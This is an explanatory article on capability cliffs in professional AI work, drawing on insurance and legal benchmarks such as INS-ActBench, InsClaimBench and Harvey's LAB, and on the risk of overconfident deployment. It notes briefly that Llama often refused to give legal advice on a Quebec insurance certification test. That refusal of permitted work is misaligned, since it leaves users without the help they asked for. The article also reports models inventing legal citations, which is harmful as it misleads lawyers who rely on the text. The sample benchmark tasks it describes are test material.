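# Capability cliffs in expert-level professional work and the hazard of overconfident deployment

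## What is a capability cliff in professional work?

*INS-ActBench* (Chen, Lin and Xu, 2026) compared the language model GPT-5.5 with five people who had actuarial training. The model answered 93.3% of multiple-choice questions from actuarial examinations correctly, while the people answered 84.4% correctly. On insurance cases, where the answer depends on a long file about a company, the model's score fell to 56.3%, while the people scored 79.6%.

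A drop of this kind is a capability cliff, meaning a large fall in a model's success over a small increase in how specialised or demanding the task is. The models here are large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The cliff matters most for expert-level tasks, which, unlike exam questions, normally go to a qualified practitioner and have to meet the standards of the profession. The actuarial figures measure the cliff only roughly, because the comparison group had just five people and a case answer earned credit only when every chosen option matched the key.

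### Three drops under one name

People use "capability cliff" and similar phrases for three things. One is the drop in performance when a model has to apply knowledge rather than just recall it, which the actuarial figures illustrate. A model can recall the formulas and still lose marks when it must find the inputs in a file, choose the right formula and complete the calculation.

Another kind of capability cliff is a drop in performance when a single kind of task passes some level of difficulty. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of reasoning problems with adjustable difficulty, reports a "difficulty cliff". The results of OpenAI's o3-mini fell by 71.9% on code problems and by 25.6% on algorithm problems between the easy and hard settings. These figures are historical, since o3-mini is now an old model.

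The phrase also covers the drop in performance between common and rare specialities. GPT-4 reached the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing test for lawyers in much of the United States, yet models of that generation often invented citations when the question concerned an obscure or local jurisdiction, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). The work need not be harder for a person. A lawyer who practises in a small jurisdiction finds its case law easy, but a model has little text about it to learn from. Giving the model the local statutes may help, but extra documents will probably do much less for a model that already has the right ones and picks the wrong method.

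"Cliff" can also describe two different shapes of decline. On a steep slope, success falls fast but continuously, so results on slightly easier tasks give some warning. At a threshold, success holds up to a point and collapses just beyond it. Claiming a threshold requires much better evidence. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, makes that claim outright: "The cliff is not a gradient." DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept about 89% accuracy on single facts and fell to about 23% on questions about what someone would see from another viewpoint. But scores partly recovered at the two levels above, which suggests that viewpoint questions are a different sort of question and not simply the next step up in difficulty.

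Even a sharp jump may be specific to one family of models. *ContractBench* (2026), which tests software agents and doesn't involve legal contracts, found a jump between the versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The older Qwen 2.5 family scored zero at every size up to 32 billion parameters and only 23.2% at 72 billion.

Tests of professional work usually compare two or three kinds of task. Comparing two kinds can show how far the success rate falls, but not whether it falls gradually or suddenly.

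### What the work demands beyond an exam answer

An exam question supplies the facts, states the problem and often lists the possible answers, while a practitioner's assignment does little of this. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a test that Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, built around this difference. It tests agents, which are models that work in steps with tools such as file access, search, spreadsheets or code. The instructions average fifty words, about what a partner might write to an associate.

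In one task, the agent receives the documents for the fictional $458 million purchase of Crestview Software Solutions and must report on change-of-control provisions, the clauses that give the other party to a contract certain rights when a company changes hands. The folder holds eight material contracts among other papers that may or may not matter, such as an annual filing and a deferred compensation plan, so the agent first has to find the relevant facts. It also has to notice problems the request doesn't name, because the task's designers planted nine legal issues across the file, including a licence that stops being exclusive after the sale. The parts of the report then have to agree with each other. The agent must add up the total financial exposure, put the required consents on one timeline and reconcile definitions that differ between contracts.

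Some of the facts that matter are not in any file. The blog post *Depth Over Breadth* (2026), by a computer scientist, gives the example of invoice coding. An invoice shows the supplier's name, the date and the total, but almost never the internal account the customer should charge it to, because the supplier does not know the customer's books.

Choosing the method is a separate skill. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the instructions of a 2016 competition for statisticians and collected 20 independent attempts. The task was to write one program that estimates the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets without random assignment. Three programs did not run, eight did about as well as the middle of the original field, and two produced errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations. None of the 20 tried Bayesian additive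 regression trees, a class of methods consistently among the best for this problem. This is one task, and newer models have since replaced the one tested, but an average score on exam questions would not have revealed the missing method or the size of the worst errors.

Finally, a professional has to know when to refer a matter to someone else. The medical cases in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, come from electronic consultations, in which a physician has decided to write to a specialist for advice. Exams seldom reward that decision, and multiple-choice scoring can discourage it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that a model that always guesses gains accuracy on medical questions but becomes a worse aid to clinical decisions. When a system passes a case to a qualified person, this is called escalation.

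*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that leading models already do well on open-ended business cases when judged against instructors' own solutions. But each test was a single exchange, so the results do not cover work that takes many steps.

### How testers measure whole pieces of work

An answer key isn't enough to mark a memo or a financial model, so graders usually check the work against a rubric, a list of criteria written by experts. The rubric for the Crestview report has 57 pass-or-fail criteria. Other rubrics award points. Those in *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of financial modelling, begin with a condition that screens out invalid submissions and then score between 5 and 11 categories.

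A pass-or-fail rubric gives two summary figures that can differ widely. The criterion pass rate is the share of all rubric criteria that a model's work meets, so a report that meets 54 of 57 scores 94.7%. The all-pass rate is the share of tasks on which the work meets every criterion. That report would count as a failure, and a model that meets every criterion on two tasks out of ten scores 20%. On Harvey's held-out tasks, the leading model on 19 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, had a criterion pass rate of 96.3% and an all-pass rate of 27.1%, according to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026).

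Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap. If a model had a 0.963 probability of meeting each of 57 criteria, independently of the others, its probability of meeting them all would be 0.963^57, or about 12%. The actual figure is higher, probably because misses cluster in certain tasks and rubrics differ in length. Grupen and colleagues defend the strict measure by arguing that a deal report with eight of ten risks is materially incomplete, since either missing risk could change the deal. This argument is strongest when nobody will check the report again; a supervising lawyer may still find a draft with one wrong date useful.

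Another measure, pass^k, is the probability that a model succeeds on the same task in all of k independent attempts. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced it for work such as customer service, where consistency matters. Testers run each task n times, count the c successes, compute C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and average the results over the tasks. With 8 successes in 10 runs, pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. The older pass@k, which gives higher scores, is the probability of at least one success in k attempts. For the same runs and k = 2, it is 98%.

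If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, pass^k is that chance to the power k, so 90% reliability on one attempt becomes 66% over four. Real runs often depart from this, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes. A model that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the other also averages 90%, but its pass^k stays at 90% however many times testers repeat the runs. This model is much easier to manage because it always fails on the same tasks. Models are somewhat inconsistent even on elementary questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, the top five models scored 96% to 98% on one attempt but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed across repeated runs and close variants of a question.

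Experts are slow and expensive graders, so a language model, called an LLM judge, often grades another model's work against a rubric or reference answer. Vals AI uses two judges for Harvey's 120 held-out tasks and averages their verdicts, so Gemini 4 Argon's score of 27.1% means 65 passes in 240 gradings.

Two kinds of error recur in all these professions. A hallucination is content that the model states as fact but that is invented or unsupported by its sources. A brief with 20 citations, two to cases that do not exist and one to a real case that does not support the point, contains three hallucinations. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells legal research tools, lists the misuse of real authority among the failures that simple scoring can hide. An omission error is a failure to include something that a competent professional would have. A consultation note that gives five sound recommendations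 but leaves out a sixth, urgent one contains an omission error but no false sentence, so checking each statement against the record would not find the error. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors across the models that Wu and colleagues evaluated.

### From the jagged frontier to tests of whole tasks

The best-known name for the unevenness of AI ability, the "jagged technological frontier", comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), which reported an experiment with management consultants. In the version that *Organization Science* published in March 2026, Dell'Acqua and colleagues explain that two tasks can seem equally hard to a knowledge worker but fall on opposite sides of the frontier, so that AI help improves the work on one and worsens it on the other. The term originally described people working with AI, but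 later writers apply it to models on their own. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the similar phrase "jagged intelligence" in this second sense. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the unevenness as a difference in "shape", since a model and a person can get the same score on a test but have quite different abilities. GPT-4, for instance, counted less accurately when the correct answer was an uncommon number.

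Exams have become less useful as evidence since 2023. In *Frontier Large Language Models on the 2026 Spanish MIR Examination* (2026), Carpio Salmerón, Carazo-Casas and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 answered 199 of 200 questions correctly on Spain's entrance exam for medical residents. Physicians who teach candidates for the exam scored 194, and the average candidate scored 131. The researchers caution against reading the result as autonomous clinical reasoning. In finance, Patel, Chen and colleagues report in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) that six models passed all three levels of mock Chartered Financial Analyst exams. By April 2026 the testing company Vals AI had stopped running MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, on new models. Thirteen models had passed 95%, and o1, a model from 2024, still ranked first on Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026). If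 two years of progress make no visible difference to the results, a test can no longer rank models, let alone show where they fail. The informative evidence now comes from tests of whole tasks.

However, exam scores are still easy to quote, which creates the hazard of overconfident deployment: relying on a system beyond the range in which it has been shown to work. The overconfidence is in the organisation's decision, so it can occur even with a well-calibrated model, one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right, if nobody has tested the model for the job. An insurer that hands its case analysis to a model because it scored 93.3% on exam questions has deployed it overconfidently, even if the first few analyses are correct.

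In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) shows how an accurate average score can mislead, using a bridge whose spans represent gaps in an AI tool's knowledge. Suppose half the spans are 2 metres long and sturdy, and half are 8 metres long and weak. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A user who can tolerate gaps of up to 6 metres would wrongly accept the tool based on the 5-metre average. Doubling the number of supports shortens every span but keeps their proportions, so headline scores can rise while surprising failures continue. The calculation assumes that a user's tasks are spread evenly along the bridge. An organisation that knows where the long spans are can avoid them, and in Gans's model such a user gains from a tool that a user without that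 knowledge should refuse.

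## How well do models do insurance work?

Insurance work includes setting prices, deciding which applicants to accept, advising customers and paying claims. Models from 2025 and 2026 have much of the general knowledge it requires. They do worse when the answer depends on a particular company's file, a local law, an insurer's own rules or the wording of one policy.

### Actuarial work

Actuaries estimate the cost of future claims so that an insurer can set premiums and hold enough money in reserve. In 2025 the calculations alone were too hard for most models. *Design, Results and Industry Implications* (Zhou, Ma et al., 2025) tested 11 models on CUFEInse, a set of 14,430 Chinese insurance questions. On the actuarial part, most models scored below 40 out of 100, including GPT-4o with 30, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80.

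By July 2026 the best models had mastered this kind of question. INS-ActBench, which Chen and colleagues at Fudan University built from the exam materials of 16 actuarial associations, has 12,050 questions at three levels. The knowledge level has 9,749 multiple-choice questions with one right answer each. The 1,149 case questions come with company files that average 58,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) and reach 175,000. In the 1,152 practice-level tasks, models must write code that fills in a spreadsheet or runs an analysis in the statistical language R. The result must fall within 0.2% of the reference answer.

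| | Knowledge | Cases | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 56.3% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 55.5% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.1% | 43.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.9% | 24.8% | 47.2% |
| People with actuarial training | 84.4% | 79.6% | 84.9% |

Memorisation probably does not explain the high knowledge scores. GPT-5.5 scored 94.5% on exam questions from May 2026, which are unlikely to have been in its training data, and 93.2% on older ones.

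The human group consisted of one person with a doctorate in actuarial science, three with master's degrees and one undergraduate. Each answered 100 sampled questions per level, offline, with Excel, R and textbooks, while the models answered the full set. The lowest individual human scores, 72% on cases and 77% on practice, were higher than every model's, so the gap was not due to a single strong performer.

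One sample case question lists eight statements about a fictional airline's debts, six of them correct, and under strict scoring an answer that selects only five of the six earns nothing. When Chen and colleagues gave half credit for partly correct selections, GPT-5.5 rose to 64.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 69.5%, both still below the people's score under strict scoring. They conclude that models tend to miss correct options more than they choose wrong ones. The figures support this for Gemini but probably not for GPT-5.5. If half credit went only to incomplete answers with no wrong options, GPT-5.5's gain of 8 points means that 16% of its answers fit that description. It failed 43.7% of the questions under strict scoring, so most of its failures would have included a false statement.

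Chen and colleagues sorted the errors on the practice tasks by cause. Some were tool-call failures, in which the model failed to start the spreadsheet or R operation. In other cases, the model read the wrong cells or misused a function. The remaining errors were in the actuarial modelling, where the code ran and returned a number but the model had chosen the wrong method or formula or made a mistake in the derivation. Tool-call failures were only a small share of the errors, so better software connections would fix few of them.

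Scores also varied by which association the questions came from. On practice tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 80% on material from the North American and British associations but 61% on material from the 13 others, which include those of Japan, India and Brazil. Chen and colleagues attribute such differences to national regulation. On cases, however, GPT-5.5 did best on the smaller associations' material, scoring 74%, compared with 55% on the North American material and 43% on the British. Some associations may simply set harder questions, and there is no way to separate that from the effect of local rules using these scores.

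### Advice under local law

Quebec offers a clearer test of local knowledge because its civil law differs from the common law behind most English-language legal text. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Quebec Insurance*, Beauchemin and Khoury (2026) tested 51 models from 2025 and earlier on AEPC-QA, which has 807 multiple-choice questions in French from 25 handbooks that prepare insurance representatives for certification. The handbooks exist only on paper, so the models had probably not seen them.

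OpenAI's o3 came first, scoring 78.7% with retrieval, in which a search system finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the question. Retrieval made little difference to o3, which scored 76.1% without it, but it raised the score of DeepSeek's reasoning model from 36.3% to 71.8%. Other models did much worse with retrieval. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 74.7% to 14.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 61.5% to 1.0%.

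Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so confusion about the law cannot be the main reason for these results. Beauchemin and Khoury found that Gemini often wrote long explanations when the test required a single letter, and that Llama often refused to give legal advice. Some of the explanations may have been right, but the same behaviour could still break a product designed for short answers, and a company that had tested the model only without retrieval would have had no warning.

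Specialised training has had mixed results. Finix-S1, which Ant Group trained on insurance data, came first overall in CUFEInse with 89.5 points, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 85.1, but in Quebec a small model adapted to French finished last. Even Finix-S1 scored only 83 on writing sales text that complies with regulation. Zhou and colleagues report that general models tended to promise payment on diagnosis without mentioning the policy's exclusions.

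### Underwriting by an insurer's own rules

An underwriter decides whether to insure an applicant and on what terms. Much of that decision depends on rules that insurers keep private, so a model cannot have learned them in training. In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026), Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues at the data company Snorkel AI describe UNDERWRITE, a test they built around a fictional insurer with help from professional underwriters. Each agent can consult the insurer's guidelines and database and talk to a simulated underwriter, who reveals at most two facts about the applicant at a time.

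In one type of task, the agent must decide whether the applicant counts as a small business. The official criteria use the 2012 edition of an industry classification, but the agent has direct access only to the 2022 codes. It must use two more tables to convert the code to the 2012 edition, look up whether the limit for that industry is based on revenue or number of employees, and then get the right figure from the underwriter.

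Across 300 tasks, the share of correct final answers from 13 models released in 2025 ranged from 30% to 90.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, followed by GPT-5 and Grok 4 at 83.3% each. When Dsouza and colleagues required Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to succeed in all four runs of a task (pass^4), correctness fell by roughly 20%, so even the best agent probably failed at least once on more than a quarter of the tasks.

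The smaller models often relied on general knowledge instead of the insurer's rules. When asked to recommend further products, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano named products that were not in the guidelines 58% to 66% of the time. These were common types of insurance, but this insurer did not sell them. Some of the models also requested details from the underwriter that were relevant only to those products.

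To see how much the unusual rules mattered, Dsouza and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how surprising each correct answer was. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller of the two Claude models tested, was right on almost all of the least surprising tasks but only 66% of the most surprising. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 92% of the least surprising and 88% of the most surprising, even though it had supplied half of the ratings.

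Tool use was again a minor problem. Agents made at least one tool error in 32% of conversations, but the number of errors had little relation to the final score because the better agents noticed their errors and tried again.

### Deciding and paying claims

A claims handler decides a claim by applying the wording of one policy to one event. The policy covers the event under certain conditions, excludes some causes and may make exceptions to those exclusions. *InsLogicBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 110 Chinese policies to generate 2,621 fictional claims and gave eight models the full policy text with each claim. DeepSeek-R1 decided 82% of the claims correctly and GPT-5.1 78%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a system that denied every claim would have scored 66%.

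GPT-5.1 was right on 93% of the valid claims. Its accuracy fell to 64% when the claim did not meet a condition for cover and to 71% when an exclusion applied. At these rates it approved about 520 claims that it should have denied, and denied about 60 that it should have approved. An insurer that had people check only the denials would miss most of these mistakes. Exceptions to exclusions lowered the accuracy of all eight models by between 12% and 19%.

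*InsClaimBench*, published in October 2026, tests newer models and also checks whether they get the amount to pay right. Its 3,780 motor, property and health claims are also synthetic. GPT-5.6 Sol was right about whether to pay in 80.1% of cases, but right about both the decision and the amount in only 69.7%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best combined score, 73.2%. Four claims experts who worked through about a tenth of the material got 96.8% of the decisions and 96.3% of the amounts right. The comparison favours the experts because they had a list of the individual rules throughout, while the models had to decide on payment without it.

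A model can be right to approve an insurance claim and still calculate the wrong payment. In one example, a medical bill comes to 24,000 yuan. The policy does not cover 2,000 yuan of the bill, and other compensation has already met 10,000, which leaves 12,000. The policy repays half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest, so the insurer owes 5,000 + 2,000 = 7,000 yuan. A model that overlooked the other compensation would still be right to approve the claim, but it would start from 22,000 yuan and pay 17,000.

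GPT-5.6 Sol judged 95.5% of individual rules correctly but got every rule right in only 36.9% of claims. A claim involves about 23 rules on average, so if errors were independent, about 35% of claims would have none (0.955^23). The two figures are close, which suggests that the errors are spread thinly over many claims and that an insurer could not remove most of them by setting aside a few difficult cases. In 48% of all claims, the model made the right payment decision despite misjudging at least one rule, so correct payment decisions are weak evidence that the reasoning behind them was sound.

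The researchers also changed single facts in a claim to see whether the models would revise their conclusions. When a change should have reversed an intermediate judgment, such as whether the policy covered the cause of the loss, models that had been right before the change missed the reversal in 29% to 40% of cases.

Medical expense claims were the hardest for all six models, which decided between 65% and 74% of them correctly. In practice, the evidence for such claims is often in long medical records, which people also read imperfectly. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes reviewers who categorise the same information differently and miss relevant details for lack of time. The experts in *InsClaimBench* worked from files with no missing or conflicting evidence, so their score of 96.8% is probably higher than an ordinary claims department would achieve.

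### One claim from definition to payment

Liu and colleagues reproduce an answer in which a model starts from a clear definition and reaches the wrong payment. The policy pays for total disability, which includes permanent and total blindness in both eyes. It defines such blindness as corrected visual acuity below 0.02 or a visual field with a radius of less than 5 degrees. A knowledge question would test only this definition.

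The case is harder because the claimant does not ask about the definition. They write that corrected acuity in both eyes is "only 0.03" and the radius of the visual field "only 10 degrees", and ask whether the policy will pay. Both figures describe very poor sight, but neither is below the required limit, which is 0.02 for acuity and 5 degrees for the radius, so the claim fails. The model overlooked both limits and approved the claim, citing the general definition of total disability and arguing that the claimant could not work and depended entirely on the care of others.

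Suppose the insurer now enters the claim in a payment spreadsheet, and the benefit is 100,000 yuan. A formula that tests the measurements, `=IF(OR(0.03<0.02,10<5),100000,0)`, returns 0. If the spreadsheet instead uses the model's verdict as its input and pays whenever the verdict is "Approved", it returns 100,000. The second formula also works as designed, so someone who checked only the spreadsheet would find no error. To find it, they would have to compare the two numbers in the letter with the policy.

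### Tests that the newest models pass

Some insurance tests no longer challenge the best models. In *How well does AI handle insurance tasks?* (November 2026), by the insurance start-up Coverage Cat, five of 12 models passed all 48 tasks that involved completing an insurance application. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were among the five, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 47 tasks. The models had to find missing facts about a fictional household, compare offers, reject any cheap offer whose requirements the household did not meet, and submit the application only with the customer's consent.

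These results show that current models can follow explicit rules through several steps. They are weaker evidence about professional insurance work, because AI wrote both the scenarios and the answer keys and no independent insurance expert reviewed them. If the AI was wrong about how a type of cover works, the answer key would contain the error, and a model that made the same error would pass. AI also wrote the claim files for *InsClaimBench*, but experts defined the logic that determines the right answers, and the four claims experts checked a sample without seeing the key. The 48 tasks are also less varied than they might seem, since they come from only eight rule templates.

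The low scores in the same test can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got every value in the application right but passed only 33 of the 48 tasks. It failed the other 15 because of how it formatted its answers. When Coverage Cat specified the format more precisely and ran each task twice, the model passed 95 of 96 attempts.

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are newer than GPT-5.5, so real progress may explain part of the gap between these perfect scores and GPT-5.5's 56.3% on actuarial cases. Someone would have to run the newer models on the same cases to find out how much.

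## How well do models do legal work?

Recent progress is easier to follow in law than in insurance, because three organisations have run successive models on versions of the same test since May 2026. The best models now meet about 95% of the criteria for a piece of legal work, but they meet every criterion on only a fifth to just over a quarter of tasks. Separate tests cover legal research, in which the model has to find the law as well as apply it, and where models have a longer record of inventing cases.

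### Harvey's test of law-firm assignments

The Crestview report is one task in Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). At its release on 6 May 2026, LAB had 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas and more than 75,000 rubric criteria. Grupen and colleagues explain that its designers broke real client matters into the jobs a partner would usually give to an associate. *Parthenon Law* (2026) reports a median of 57 criteria per task and a maximum of 194. An agent passes a task only if its work meets every criterion for that task.

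The Crestview report must give the deal team and the board a summary of the risks, an analysis of each contract, a severity rating for each problem and advice on how to handle it. The rubric splits each of the nine planted issues into four to nine criteria, which cover the facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action. An agent that correctly identifies the clause ending the licence's exclusivity but gives it the wrong severity rating fails the whole task.

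Harvey has a commercial interest in the results because it sells AI to law firms. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) put its recent valuation at $11 billion. Harvey also competes on its own test, and its *Post-Training Update* reports that a model it trained itself placed second on LAB. Guha, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *There is no free benchmark* that sellers of legal AI can choose tasks and measures that favor their products. Outside testers now run LAB too, which reduces this worry, but they still use Harvey's tasks and criteria.

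The leaderboards use 120 held-out tasks that Harvey keeps private. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train models on the tasks, but it also prevents outside lawyers from checking the criteria. Before the November run by Vals AI, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could have met. A single such criterion makes a task impossible, so up to 17 of the 120 tasks may have been impossible in earlier runs.

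### Scores since May 2026

In the first LAB results, from 26 May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 7.1% of the held-out tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5.4% and GPT-5.5 passed 2.1% (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, 2026). By then, leading models were scoring about 90% on Harvey's older test of shorter legal problems, up from 60% for the models of 2024 (Harvey, *Expanding BigLaw Bench*, 2026). Part of the difference is probably because LAB gives no partial credit.

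In July, the testing company Artificial Analysis published its own version, LAB-AA. Claude Fable 5 came first with 14.2%, and 13 of the 28 models failed every task (Artificial Analysis, *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA*, 2026). In early December, Astra for Law 6.2 led Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* with 20.8%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 15.0%. Both met about 94% of the criteria. Astra for Law is OpenAI's Astra model with a legal search index and instructions for legal analysis (Riley, *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*, 2026). Its lead is seven tasks out of 120, so the gap might well be different on another set of tasks.

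The rise from 7.1% to 14.2% to 20.8% does not measure progress, because the versions are not comparable. Harvey gave the agents its own tools for producing documents, while Artificial Analysis gave them only a simple tool for running code. In July, Artificial Analysis used a single model as judge. Version 1.1 has three judges, revised tasks and a penalty for hallucinations.

Comparisons within one version are safer. On LAB-AA v1.1, GPT-6 Astra, a model from September, scored 8.6%, and its November successor scored 15.0% at less than half the cost per task. On the version that Vals AI runs, the same two models scored 7.1% and 16.3%. The success rate roughly doubled in about two months in both set-ups.

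All three leaderboards rank only models. A partner might find at least one gap in most associates' drafts too, so a score of 20.8% does not prove that the models do worse than lawyers would on the same tasks.

### Work that meets the rubric but contains false statements

A rubric lists what a piece of work should contain, so it often misses things that should not be there. A report could meet all 57 criteria and still describe a contract term that does not exist. In version 1.1, Artificial Analysis therefore added a check that compares each piece of work with the task's source documents. A hallucination is material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and minor if it is an error that probably would not affect the legal interpretation. One material hallucination reduces the score for that task to zero.

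The check matters most for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. It met 96.0% of the criteria, the highest rate among the 15 best entries, but its all-pass rate was only 8.9% and it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task, or about 200 misleading statements across the 120 tasks. Astra for Law averaged 0.03 hallucinations per task, or about four in total. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 0.06 at its highest effort setting and 0.03 at the lower ones.

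If Muse Spark's hallucinations were spread randomly across tasks, only about 19% of its work would be free of them (e^−1.68). A firm that chose a model by criterion pass rate would pick Muse Spark over Astra for Law, then have to search nearly every report for a serious falsehood.

The check may also explain much of the disagreement between the two current leaderboards, since Vals AI grades only against the rubric.

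| Model | All-pass rate, Vals AI, 19 November 2026 | All-pass rate with hallucination check, Artificial Analysis, early December 2026 | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.1% | 11.1% | 0.05 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

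The two OpenAI models, which rarely hallucinate, score about the same on both. Muse Wonder Full, Qwen4 Max and Grok 4.7 hallucinate much more often and score about half as high when the check applies. Claude Fable 5.2 does not fit this pattern, so the different tools and judges must matter too.

### Differences between practice areas

The best model overall is often not the best in a given field of law. In Harvey's May results, GPT-5.5 was well behind the Claude models overall but led in regulated industries and work for emerging companies, which involve more searching for information. Claude Opus 4.7 led in corporate transactions and funds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 led in privacy, tax and work for private clients.

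These rankings could easily change because they are based on so few tasks. The 120 held-out tasks include only five per practice area, so passing one more task raises a model's score in that area by 20 points. The average pass rate across all the models that Vals AI tested was highest in energy and natural resources, at 30.5%, but perhaps only because those five tasks were easy.

Criterion pass rates are steadier because five tasks usually have a few hundred criteria in total. The models' ranking still changes between practice areas, but the margins are mostly small. The five models with the highest overall criterion pass rates all scored between 97.3% and 97.9% on corporate mergers and acquisitions. The gap was wider in intellectual property, where Gemini 4 Argon met 98.4% of the criteria and Muse Ember met 95.2%, but Muse Ember was slightly ahead in energy.

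### Working habits that go with success

During its May runs, Harvey also recorded which documents the agents opened, when they searched, when they started to write and whether they went back to check. Grupen and colleagues then compared the all-pass rates of runs with and without certain habits.

Agents that checked a draft and then changed it scored 1.5 percentage points higher on average. Those that checked a draft, whether or not they changed it, scored 0.8 points higher, and those that read more than 90% of the documents before drafting scored 0.4 points higher. Agents that never reviewed their draft scored 1.2 points lower. Those that made five or more tool calls in a single turn scored 0.5 points lower, perhaps because a broad search with little direction brings in irrelevant material.

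These differences are large given that the best model passes only 7.1% of tasks, but they are correlations. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest and also most visibly corrected its own work. If it did better for some other reason, such as understanding contracts more accurately, revision would still correlate with success even if it contributed nothing. Task difficulty could have a similar effect, because an agent that finds a task easy may have more room to revise. A firm could find out whether revision helps by telling one model to revise its work on half of its attempts at the same tasks.

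### Legal research

Language models' best-known legal error is inventing cases. In 2024, Dahl and colleagues asked public chatbots about US federal court cases and found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2 (recounted in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, 2026). Legal publishers offered products that use retrieval, and some sellers advertised them as hallucination-free. The leading products hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time when Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested them in 2024 (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025).

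The lower figure was for Lexis+ AI and the higher for Westlaw's tool. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and those of Lexis+ AI 219, according to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024), and a longer answer has more statements that can be wrong. If Lexis+ AI's answers had been as long as Westlaw's, with no change in its error rate per word, about 26% would have contained a hallucination. Length could therefore explain roughly half the gap.

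Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, responded that its own tests found a 10% error rate. Guha and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company can explain the discrepancy without seeing the questions it used. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* describes how most sellers have since stopped promising hallucination-free tools.

Retrieval makes a model less likely to invent a case, but a real case it cites may come from another jurisdiction or have been overruled by a later decision. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that graders should judge whether each source supports the specific claim, in the right court and at the right date. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently over eight generations of ChatGPT models, and that GPT-5.1 produced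 them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

Newer tests give agents search tools and grade the whole answer. In March 2026, Harvey introduced *BigLaw Bench: Research*, a set of US case-law problems, collected with Snorkel AI, that leading models could not solve even with web search. In one, the model must decide whether a buyer broke a purchase agreement by reorganising a business in ways that could reduce a later payment to the seller. Because the designers picked problems that models fail, the collection can show how models go wrong but not how often they would fail in ordinary practice.

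*Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, 2026) also reports that answers meeting less than 60% of the criteria are unhelpful to a lawyer. Above that level, even a slightly wrong analysis can save time if it cites the main cases. This standard is much more lenient than the one Harvey applies in LAB, but it suits an answer that a lawyer will use only as a starting point.

*Legal Research Bench* (2026) reports success rates on Vals AI's test of legal research. Practising lawyers wrote the questions and rubrics. In one sample question, a Virginia haulage company chooses two refrigerated trailers, which a finance company buys and leases to it. The trailers stop cooling, the manufacturer goes bankrupt and the haulage company stops paying. The agent has to recognise that this is a finance lease, under which the customer must keep paying even if the goods fail, and support the answer with Virginia law.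 An answer is marked wrong if any link among its cited sources is invalid.

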